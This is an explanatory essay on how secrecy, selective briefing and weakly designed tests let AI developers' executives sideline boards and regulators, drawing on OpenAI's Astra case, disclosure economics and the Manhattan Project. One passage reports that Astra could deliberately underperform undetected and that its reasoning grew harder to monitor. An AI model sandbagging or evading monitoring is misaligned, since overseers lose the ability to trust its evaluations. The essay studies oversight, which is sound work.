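# How secrecy and control of information can sideline the overseers of an AI developer

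## How overseers of an AI developer learn what it is doing

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most advanced AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, lets its own staff use it, and then usually sells access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems therefore exist inside the developer first, and that outsiders know very little about how the company uses them there.

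An overseer is any body with the right to check, delay or stop what a developer does. The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can overrule management. A board safety committee is a smaller group of directors who review safety decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can call for an outside review of the company's risk reports. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, usually cannot stop anything, but they can examine a model and publish what their agreement with the company allows. Governments can pass laws, demand reports and punish companies that break the rules.

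All of these bodies depend on the developer for most of what they know. Even an evaluator that runs its own tests can use only the model and the time that the company gives it. An overseer can therefore keep its formal authority, the legal right to decide, while whoever holds the information gains real authority over the decision. For example, a board with a veto can't use it on a plan it never learns about.

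### The path of one test result

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found in testing that Astra, a model it had not yet released, appeared able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI has published its rules for handling capability results like this one, along with several dates from the case, so an outsider can trace much of the path the result took.

Information about what OpenAI's Astra model could do began with the staff who tested it. One test, ExploitBench, presents a model with 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety report on the model, cautions that the score might be too high, because Astra could have seen these old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the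 intended flaw but recalled a different one from memory and got in that way. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. The people who write up the tests decide whether a manager learns all this or only the 100% score.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for a Capabilities Report that gives the test scores and any observations that affect how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The policy requires the tests to come before deployment but sets no deadline in days. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or it can ask for deeper testing. It then sends a recommendation, with reasons, to the chief executive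 or the chief executive's delegate, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without waiting for the group.

This stage went quickly with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human involvement, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

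The rules are much looser about when a result should reach the board. The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes". The committee may review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders, and the board may reverse a decision. But the framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a result and doesn't specify what form the report must take. OpenAI announced in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the executives whose decisions the committee reviews also prepare its briefings. The committee can ask for more information, but only if it knows that there is more. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its August post. The directors may still have heard about the result that same night, but readers of the post could not tell.

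Outsiders were the last to learn, and OpenAI chose which of them would see what. In August it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, studied whether people could still follow the model's reasoning, and noted that limited time had made its analysis less thorough. On 1 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and disclosed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Fortune (2026) reported the news the same day, relying on OpenAI's account. OpenAI released the model and the full system card on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice.

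That first notice went beyond what the framework required, since OpenAI commits there only to publishing results for major deployments, and may redact or summarise them. The company deserves credit for that, but it also means the public heard in early August because executives chose to tell them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, is stricter about form and timing. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve it. They must then "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal criticism of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If there is an outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.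 A separate 30-day limit applies to a model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks than any Anthropic has publicly analysed, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic itself decides that the model poses such risks.

Anthropic's directors are entitled to receive a report, while OpenAI's committee has the right to request one. In both companies, the executives normally decide first and the board hears afterwards. Anthropic's one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report if a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers are creating similar risks anyway.

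### Need-to-know secrecy, selective briefing and withheld results

Need-to-know is the rule that people receive only the information their task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. Armies rely on it. Thousands of people helped plan the Normandy landings of 1944, but only a few knew the whole plan. Dividing an organisation's knowledge in this way is called compartmentalization. AI developers do it too. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists need-to-know among the conditions for access to the company's systems and data.

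The rule becomes a problem for oversight when someone applies it to the overseers. Suppose a director asks for the test logs of an unreleased model, and the head of security replies that only the project's staff need them. The director can still vote to halt the project, but she would be voting on something she cannot examine. Whoever defined "need" has in effect decided how much oversight there will be.

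Selective briefing means giving an overseer true but incomplete information, chosen by the party under review. OpenAI's posts about Astra show how easily this can happen, although OpenAI wrote them for the public and not for its board. In the update of 1 September, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59% for its predecessor. It also reported that Astra never went after decoy targets that the predecessor had tried to reach in 56% of tests. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers told it to. OpenAI had said it would give more details at launch, and it did. But a committee voting on 2 September with only the first post would have read nothing false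 and still not have known about these later findings, which bear directly on how far to trust the tests.

A capability result is withheld when the overseer never receives it, or receives it only after the decision it should have informed. For example, a test in March shows that an unreleased model can copy itself to outside servers. Executives don't tell the board until the launch review in June, and hundreds of employees use the model every day in between. The board can still decide whether to launch the model, but it has lost three months in which it might have restricted internal deployment, the use of the model within the company.

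Everyone in that example may have meant no harm. The tester may have thought the result was preliminary, and a manager may have wanted a second run before telling the directors. The board can't tell concealment from a delayed report by what reaches it, which is one reason to keep asking which one happened.

A chief executive who wanted to escape oversight could also do so openly, by getting directors replaced, ending an evaluator's contract or rewriting the rules, but those moves leave a record. Anthropic cannot change its policy without the approval of its board, in consultation with the Trust, and it publishes a log of the changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI laws in California and the European Union, commits it to presenting material updates to the committee and publishing them within 30 days. Neither company has a comparable procedure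 for leaving information out of a briefing. Directors who lose a seat or a veto know it and can object, resign or sue, but they usually don't know when they have lost information, and investors and regulators go on assuming that the board is watching.

### Secrecy towards outsiders and secrecy towards overseers

AI developers have good reasons to keep secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gets the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. Foreign intelligence services have the means to attempt such a theft, and an employee could attempt it from inside, so OpenAI screens its personnel and monitors for unusual activity. Some test results are also dangerous to publish. When Astra found the two previously unknown software flaws, OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Publishing the details first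 would have shown attackers how to break in.

Developers also have an ordinary commercial motive for secrecy. Stix and colleagues argue that a company that uses its best AI to speed up its own research can pull further ahead of competitors, and so has reason to reveal less about that AI.

Internal secrecy can also support oversight. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic suggests that developers of very capable models will probably need internal barriers that apply to everyone, including the chief executive, so that no insider can use a model to cause a catastrophe.

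These reasons mostly concern outsiders, though, and they are weaker grounds for withholding information from a company's own directors, who are few and owe the company legal duties. Anthropic has committed to sharing final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. A company that does this can hardly cite the risk of leaks as a reason to withhold information from a few directors.

An AI developer has serious reasons to limit what its overseers see. Each extra reader gives spies another person to target, and outside directors often have other businesses. For example, the members OpenAI named to its committee in 2024 included the chief executive of Quora, another technology company. These are reasons to withhold weights, working attack code and training methods, which an overseer seldom needs. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a model has crossed a threshold,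 how sure the testers are, or what the company has done since.

Evaluators and governments oversee a developer from outside, so it can reasonably worry more about what they might leak. When Anthropic commissions an outside review, it removes from the reviewers' copy only what it is legally prohibited from sharing or must withhold to protect its own legal rights. The public version has larger cuts, and the reviewers comment publicly on whether those cuts were reasonable. Stix and colleagues propose a similar approach for governments, in which a developer would share a highly advanced system's capabilities, test results and safety measures with the relevant agencies and with cleared staff before using the system internally.

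### What to ask of each case

The cases that follow range from a wartime weapons programme to a bank, and the same questions apply to all of them.

The people under review often decide what their overseer hears, as with the briefings that OpenAI's leaders give the Safety and Security Committee.

A general right to demand reports helps only a director who already suspects that something is missing. A fixed schedule or a required list of contents works better because it makes gaps visible. If Anthropic let seven months pass without a Risk Report, anyone checking the dates would notice. An omission within a report that arrived on time would be much harder to spot.

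Overseers can also learn facts from employee reports and outside reviews. Anthropic's employees can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board receives a quarterly update on those reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic introduced a requirement to brief the trustees regularly at the same time. OpenAI's employees can also raise concerns about breaches of its Preparedness Framework, but the framework doesn't require such concerns to reach the board's committee.

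## Why a board with a veto can still be powerless: a worked example

### Formal and real authority

The standard account of formal and real authority is Aghion and Tirole's economic theory paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). It starts from the sociologist Max Weber's observation that officials can largely control a bureaucracy they do not own, and explains this by differences in knowledge. A superior can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims don't clash too badly.

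The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks into possible projects and recommends one. Its first example is a board and its management. If the principal learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best. If only the agent learns this, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could turn out far worse for her. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal keeps formal authority.

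Suppose the directors work out the options for themselves 20% of the time, and management does so 90% of the time. The board then makes the choice in 20% of decisions. Management makes it in 90% of the remaining 80%, or 72% of the total, and in the last 8% nobody knows enough to act. The minutes would show the board approving all 92%. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but it still depended on him for much of what it knew.

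Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority downwards, including overload and urgency. They note that directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to approve it. They also see a benefit in the shift, since an agent who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects. Someone who wants a board to catch dangers would probably give that benefit less weight.

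The manager may also have a reason to keep the board ignorant. Suppose he would get 30% as much benefit from the board's favourite project as from his own, and he expects to identify his own 80% of the time. He does better if the board stays uninformed, so he won't volunteer anything that makes its investigation easier. In the model, this happens whenever the first percentage is lower than the second. If the manager held the formal right to decide, he would have nothing to fear from a well-informed board and would gain from its suggestions.

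However, the principal's formal authority becomes worthless only if she prefers any project the agent might plausibly propose to no project. If some of his possible proposals would harm her, and he can prove that this one would not, she can refuse to approve anything until he does. A board overseeing a dangerous technology is in that position, so its veto should force the agent to disclose the evidence, but whether it does depends on what the board knows about the testing.

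### Staying silent about a bad result

Suppose a board must approve each new AI system before the company deploys it. Deploying a safe system is worth +10 to the board, deploying a dangerous one costs it 100, and stopping a system is worth 0. If q is the chance that the system is dangerous, approval is worth

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

which is at least zero only when q is at most 1/11, or about 9.1%. The executives want approval whatever the system is like, and the board knows this about them.

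In this example, a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous. With no further information, the board approves it, for an expected payoff of 4.5. A test can distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones without error. If the board always saw the result, it would stop the dangerous systems and approve the rest, raising the expected payoff to 9.5.

The board can't tell whether the executives have run the test, though. Let p be the probability that they have. The executives show the board a good result, but say nothing if the result is bad or if they never ran the test. They can't forge a result.

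A dangerous system always leads to silence, because no good result exists for the executives to show. That accounts for 0.05 of all cases. A safe system leads to silence only if the executives didn't test it, which accounts for 0.95(1 − p). So a board that hears nothing should put the chance of danger at

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95(1 − p))

| Chance that the executives ran the test (p) | Chance of danger, given silence | Board's best decision |
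|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | Approve |
| 20% | 6.2% | Approve |
| 40% | 8.1% | Approve |
| 60% | 11.6% | Stop |
| 90% | 34.5% | Stop |
| 100% | 100% | Stop |

The chance of danger reaches 1/11 when p is 9/19, or about 47%. Below that point the board approves every system, including the ones the executives know to be dangerous. At p = 40%, the executives know of the danger in 2 systems out of every 100, and the board approves those two along with the other 98. Given what the directors know, approval is the right decision every time, so they never use the veto.

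When p is above 47%, staying silent hurts the executives. At p = 60%, the board stops every system it hears nothing about, and most of those are safe systems that nobody tested. The executives would then do better to test every system and show the board their good results.

The board acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If the executives test 90% of systems but the directors think the figure is 30%, the directors will take silence to mean a 7% chance of danger and approve, when the true chance is 34.5%.

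The executives can hide a bad result only if they can also hide whether they ran the test. If the directors know that a test took place last Tuesday and nobody has mentioned the outcome, they can infer that it was bad. A complete, dated list of tests would let them do this for every test.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out this logic in 1981, for a sender who must tell the truth but need not tell the whole truth. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) gives a simple version. Suppose the news can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the sender can either prove the number or keep quiet. If only senders with news above 0.5 speak up, listeners will take silence to mean 0.25 on average. Anyone with news between 0.25 and 0.5 then gains by speaking up too. The same reasoning applies to each new cut-off until no sender gains by keeping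 quiet, a process economists call unravelling.

Unravelling stops if the sender might have no news at all. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. In his model the manager learns something only with a certain probability, which is p in the example above, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

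Schaefer (2022) adds leaks to Dye's model and finds that they make hiding harder but successful hiding more rewarding. In the board example with p = 60% and no leaks, the board stops any system it hears nothing about. Suppose half of all hidden bad results now leak to the directors. If they still hear nothing about a system, the chance that it is dangerous is 8.4% instead of 11.6%, so they approve it. Their average payoff rises slightly, from 5.7 to 6.0, because they no longer stop safe systems that nobody tested. But they also approve 3.5 dangerous systems in every 100, up from none. A whistleblowing channel is still worth having, but a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a system is safe.

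### Choosing the test

Executives can also report every result truthfully and still get their way, provided they choose the test.

Suppose the payoffs stay the same but the chance of danger rises to 10%. That is just above 1/11, so a board with no other information would stop the system and get 0. With a perfect test, it would approve the system only in the 90% of cases where it is safe, and get 9 on average. The executives instead choose a test that all safe systems and 90% of dangerous ones pass. They tell the board exactly how the test works and hide nothing.

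Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and all of them pass. Of the 100 dangerous ones, 90 pass. That makes 990 passes, of which exactly 1 in 11 is dangerous. At that risk approval is just acceptable, so the board approves every system that passes, which is 99% of the total. (If the executives feared that undecided directors would vote no, they could pick a test that only 89% of dangerous systems pass.) The board's expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.09 × 100 = 0, the same as if it had stopped every system without reading the briefing.

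The veto forces the executives to run some test, which catches 10 of the 100 dangerous systems. Without it, they would deploy all 1,000 systems, and the board's expected payoff would be −1. The veto raises that payoff only to 0, whereas a fully informed board with the same veto would have an expected payoff of 9.

Such a test is easy to build. If testers give a model too little time or too few tools, it will often fail to show an ability it has. The board's record would even look good, since every system it stopped was dangerous.

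The example adapts one from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor faces a judge who thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law obliges him to report everything his investigation finds, but he designs the investigation. He chooses one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and knows why he designed the investigation that way.

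This works because the decision is all or nothing. A pass makes the board confident enough to approve, while a fail lowers its confidence in a system it would have stopped anyway, so the executives lose nothing by reporting one. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend the argument to a sender who inevitably learns everything but can decide in advance how coarsely to report it, like a school that gives only broad grades. An executive who holds detailed results but sends the board only "pass", in an agreed format, is doing much the same.

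The board's best reply is to set the standard before testing starts. If m is the share of dangerous systems that pass, the board's payoff from approving every system that passes is 9 − 10m. Cutting m from 90% to 10% raises the payoff from 0 to 8. The board also loses nothing by carrying out its threat to reject weaker tests, because approving systems based on the weak test had a payoff of 0. The main difficulty is finding directors who can tell a weak test from a strong one.

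### Why a stricter board may hear less

Both examples assume that the board's character doesn't affect what the executives tell it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), a working paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007, drops that assumption.

The board in this example both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and monitoring means trying to take a decision out of his hands. He likes the advice, which improves if he tells the board what he knows. But a better-informed board will also try harder to take control from him, which he doesn't want. The more independent the board, the more strongly it reacts to what it learns.

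Suppose a chief executive gets advice worth 3 to him if he shares his information with the board, and losing control would be a loss of 20. With a lenient board, sharing raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 2, so he shares. With a strict board, the chance rises by 25 points, an expected loss of 5, so he keeps quiet. Adams and Ferreira prove that the chief executive shares his information with any board up to a certain degree of independence, but not with a more independent one.

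Shareholders can therefore gain from a friendlier board, but not always. In some versions of the model, the chief executive confides even in a fully independent board. In others, shareholders do best with a fully independent board even though he tells it nothing, because a board friendly enough to win his trust would monitor him too little.

Adams and Ferreira argue that a board can't easily punish a chief executive for keeping quiet, because directors spend little time at the firm and may not know what information they need. They add that punishing silence is a mistake if he often has nothing to report. Managers in Dye's model escape punishment for that reason. Directors' legal rights to information are also less useful if they don't know what to ask for.

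Friendliness looks like a poor remedy when the danger is severe. A board gains little from hearing about an alarming test result if people share it only because they know the board won't intervene. Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the two jobs between separate boards, as some European countries do, so that the chief executive can share information with his advisers without giving it to his monitors. The monitors then need another source of information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a later model in which boards should be less friendly the more easily they can get information. If that is right, a safety committee with its own technical staff can be much stricter than one that relies on briefings.

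### How well the models fit real boards

All of these models assume that directors draw the right conclusion from what they hear and don't hear, but people in experiments are more trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which one player held private information and could disclose it or keep quiet. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Directors seldom get such feedback, since they may never learn which silences hid something. Real executives could therefore probably stay silent and win approval at values of p well above 47%.

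The weak-test example also assumes that the executives run the test they announced and report the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where rules ensure this. For instance, major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the outcome stays the same if the executives can conceal results, as long as they can't fake them and the board knows which test they chose. A register of tests therefore keeps executives from gaining by concealing results, but it doesn't stop them from openly choosing a weak test.

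Little finds the insights of these models mostly technical, and thinks the models are poorly suited to explaining most political campaigning, partisan media and lobbying. He accepts that the sender's commitment need not be perfect, since a sender who might cheat a bit can make up for it by promising a slightly more honest policy. AI developers are partly committed. Their published policies commit them to certain kinds of test, but they write those policies themselves and can run other tests that the policies don't mention.

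Outright lying works differently. As Little shows, a sender who always wants the same decision, and can say anything without penalty, cannot persuade a rational listener. In the example with a 10% chance of danger, a board that expected forged results would stop every system, so the executives would do far worse than with a weak test reported honestly. With a 5% chance, the same board would ignore the reports and approve everything. Directors who wrongly trust a liar fall outside both cases and could lose much more.

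The models also make the harsh assumption that executives lose nothing when a dangerous system is released. A real chief executive who would bear even a modest part of the 100 might stop the system himself. The board can also face the same odds without anyone acting in bad faith, if bad results are delayed while good ones arrive promptly. The problem is that bad news reaches the board less reliably than good news. If both were lost equally often, the board would learn nothing from silence, and the chance of danger would stay at 5%.

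Companies keep their board meetings private, so direct evidence about what boards learn is scarce. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained full minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. They coded 2,459 decisions and updates from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The directors saw only one option on 99% of issues, asked for more information on 8% of issues, and went partly or wholly against the chief executive in 2.5% of votes.

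A board that approved proposals without scrutiny would produce numbers like these, but so would one whose executives mostly bring sound proposals or settle objections beforehand, in conversations the minutes don't cover. The directors did take an active part in 63% of meetings, where they asked for information, took an initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive at least once.

The evidence that stricter boards hear less is more indirect. Researchers can't simply compare strict boards with friendly ones, because who sits on a board and what the board does depend on each other, as Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach stress in a survey of the field. Kim (2016) partly avoids this problem by studying a change imposed from outside, when the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began to require independent boards. Chief executives at the affected firms became more closely connected to their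 top executives. Kim, drawing on Adams and Ferreira, explains this partly as an attempt to keep information from directors the chief executives considered too independent. The result fits the theory, but Kim measured connections between executives, not what the board failed to hear.

Committees may have a similar problem. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, found that committees made up entirely of outside directors accounted for 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010. Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Death by Committee?*, explains why this could matter. An executive who sits on a committee has a vote and good reason to share what he knows. One who attends only as a guest can influence the decision only through his information, and he may withhold or slant it. A safety committee that excludes executives but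 invites them to brief it gives them that incentive.

Directors who know executives below the chief executive might be able to get information without relying on him. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) describes how such ties could help directors ask sharper questions and pick up informal information about him. It also describes how an entrenched chief executive could instead use those ties to fill the board with friends.

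## The Manhattan Project: who was told about the bomb, and when

In the models above, the board knows what its executives are building and lacks only a test result. But most of the people entitled to question the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, didn't know what it was for. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its height and cost nearly $2 billion. Some people now propose building advanced AI in secret along the same lines. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran the project from September 1942. A three-man committee, the secretary of war, the president and Congress, which funded the project, all kept their formal authority over him.

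### How Groves divided up the knowledge

In March 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised an Army-led effort to build a bomb and demanded "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat those words as an instruction to hide even the existence of a secret project.

The Army ran the project on a need-to-know basis. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US government's National Counterintelligence Center, describes how widely the Army applied this rule. Staff worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss what other teams did. The Army split up the plant blueprints so that nobody who held a part could see much of the whole. Suppliers had to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several firms to disguise the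 purpose. Most workers didn't know exactly what their plant made. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and warned that they were sharing it only to help the workers do their jobs.

Groves also restricted what the laboratories could tell each other. In June 1943 he met Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded some subjects, including the weapons and the project's timetable. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago and talk in person. The rules were looser inside Los Alamos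 because Oppenheimer insisted on weekly talks where senior scientists could share problems. The Nuclear Museum describes this as an exception that applied only within the laboratory.

Groves justified compartmentalization as "the very heart of security", and he also thought it made people work better because they would "stick to their knitting". In his view, the project existed to make a product, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity.

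He applied the same rule to the people above him. It covered "everyone, including members of the Executive Department, military personnel and members of Congress", and rank or office alone did not entitle anyone to access. The officials who asked Congress for money therefore also decided how much its members needed to know to vote on the request.

Groves also came to control the project's security service. Its head, John Lansdale, had an officer in each regional Army command report to him without going through the commanding general, and Lansdale reported to Groves. When the War Department tried to decentralise this kind of work at the end of 1943, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the project. He used his security officers' reports to brief his superiors, so they heard about leaks and spies partly from the man responsible for preventing them.

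### What the scientists said it cost

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, made the most serious complaint. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realising they could produce enough light uranium for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said, because the facts that had to be combined were in different compartments. Eighteen months before the bombing of Hiroshima was February 1944, four months before the Normandy landings.

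Nobody can check that figure, and much of the wait was for factories that took years to build regardless of what the scientists knew. Szilard also had a long-standing quarrel with the project's management. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves recalled a warning from James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, that Szilard had wanted scientists to run the whole project.

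People with less of a grudge also saw a problem. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and said that working under the policy was like having "three hands tied behind your back". Compton asked in December 1942 for more people to be exempt from the restrictions, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, suspected that the rules on communication between Chicago and Los Alamos were too tight. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, is probably the most believable critic because he conceded so much to the Army. He said in September 1945 that it had been right to be unrelenting, but called the country's wasted talent and lost time a "stiff price".

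British officials had a different complaint. They found that the Americans used compartmentalization as a convenient excuse for withholding information from an ally.

### A committee of three

Roosevelt had set up a senior group to handle atomic policy before the Army took over. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* lists its members as Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, Conant and Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office. In September 1942 a smaller body, the Military Policy Committee, took on the job of supervising Groves more closely. Its members were Bush (with Conant as his alternate), General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell.

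Stimson had wanted a committee of seven or nine. Groves writes in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that he objected because he thought a committee that large would be slow and its members would treat it as a sideline, whereas he could keep three people properly informed.

A few people who follow a project closely may well oversee it better than nine who skim the papers, and few company directors can judge a technical report as well as Bush and Conant could. But these men were also the project's sponsors. Bush had pushed the programme from the start, and no member had the job of asking whether it should go on, or what the Army should do with the bomb. The group resembled Adams and Ferreira's friendly board, which is told a good deal because it seldom interferes.

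Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, supervised Groves even more lightly. Elsewhere in the Voices of the Manhattan Project interview, Groves said that Marshall never required reports from him, though he would have required them in Marshall's place. Groves first reported to Marshall in December 1942, when he was carrying the committee's report for the president.

### Hiding the money from Congress

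Congress could have ended the project by refusing to fund it, and the people in charge knew this. Wellerstein writes that they feared Congress because its members could cut the budget or force a public debate, whereas the Germans probably couldn't have stopped the project even if they had known about the bomb. On this account, the secrecy was partly meant to keep Congress from using its power to oversee the project.

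At first the War Department paid for the project with funds Congress had already voted for the Army's engineers, and with money from a vaguely named budget line, "Expediting Production". *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), a secret note by Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, describes how officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in closed, off-the-record sessions. That arrangement stopped working when officials estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the financial year 1945. They consulted Roosevelt, who told them to brief the leaders of both parties.

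On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the two party leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the likely power of the bomb, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. The three congressmen promised their full support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

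In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a reporter who later tried to reconstruct these events, says one senator got his invitation by telephone an hour before the meeting, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Rayburn said he had never heard of Bush before the meeting. So the legislators heard an astonishing technical claim from the officials who wanted the money, and had nobody they could ask about it.

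Seven of the 531 members of Congress knew about the bomb. Edmondson puts the spending they helped hide at $800 million. She read the debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of what was in the bill. Congress had formally approved the spending, but nearly everyone who voted for it was like a member of an AI developer's board who approves a system without knowing that a test of it exists. The officials had also asked the leaders to head off questions from other members, so the overseers who knew the most were responsible for keeping their colleagues from finding out.

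Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was the main person to resist. He sat on the House Appropriations Committee and liked to turn up at military sites to look for waste. On 23 February 1945, Engel wrote to Stimson that he had heard the project involved "breaking down the atom", and that scientists had sold the idea to the president. He thought this far-fetched. He said he would oppose the budget and air the rumours in public unless someone told him more.

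The next day Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues. In an unusually frank account to Stimson, Patterson said he had told the congressmen that he himself did not know the nature of the project, but that the ablest companies and scientists were behind it. He proposed to show Engel a rough breakdown of the War Department's spending on land, housing and roads, because he believed it would satisfy him "for the time being". The figures would have been true, but Engel could not have judged from them whether the bomb was worth the $1.2 billion the project had spent by then.

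Stimson and another congressman, John Taber, persuaded Engel not to raise his objections on the House floor, in exchange for a visit to some of the project's outlying installations. In May 1945 Groves guided Engel, Taber and three other members of the committee around the works in Tennessee for two days, and they came back convinced that the money had been well spent. Groves later wrote that they had asked him whether he needed more money, though Edmondson advises treating Groves's recollections with caution. Engel's persistence got him a visit to the project, which the Senate did not get before Japan surrendered.

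### From Senator Truman to President Truman

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated waste in the defence programme. In June 1943 its staff asked about a large plant at Pasco, Washington, part of the Hanford works, where the project would make plutonium. Stimson answered Truman himself by telephone. In a transcript of the call, reposted online as *Truman* (2005), Stimson says that the plant is part of a very important secret development, and that he is one of "two or three men in the whole world" who know about it. Truman replies that he needn't say more.

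Stimson was exaggerating a good deal. Roosevelt, Marshall, Wallace, Bush, Conant, Groves and the laboratory directors all knew, and the Soviet Union knew in part. American counterintelligence agents had discovered four months earlier that the Soviets were getting information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley.

The senator's committee later decided to visit Pasco anyway, but the War Department refused to let it. When a *Washington Post* columnist reported in late 1943 that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State, the Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread far. This kept a secret from the enemy and also prevented the public from learning that a Senate committee wanted to investigate the project.

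Truman became vice-president in January 1945. His predecessor, Wallace, had been in Roosevelt's policy group while in office, but nobody brought Truman into it. Truman got his first real hint of the bomb on 12 April, the day Roosevelt died. According to an excerpt from *American Arsenal* (2015), Stimson stayed behind after the new president's first cabinet meeting and told him about a new explosive of almost unbelievable power.

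Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April, after Stimson had written to ask for a meeting about a highly secret matter. Stimson brought a three-page memo on what the bomb might mean for the world. In it he called the bomb "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history" and warned that America would not be its only owner for long. Groves brought the 23-page *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), which said each bomb would equal between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT. It also covered the factories, security measures, raw material supplies, other countries' interest and the plan for using the weapon.

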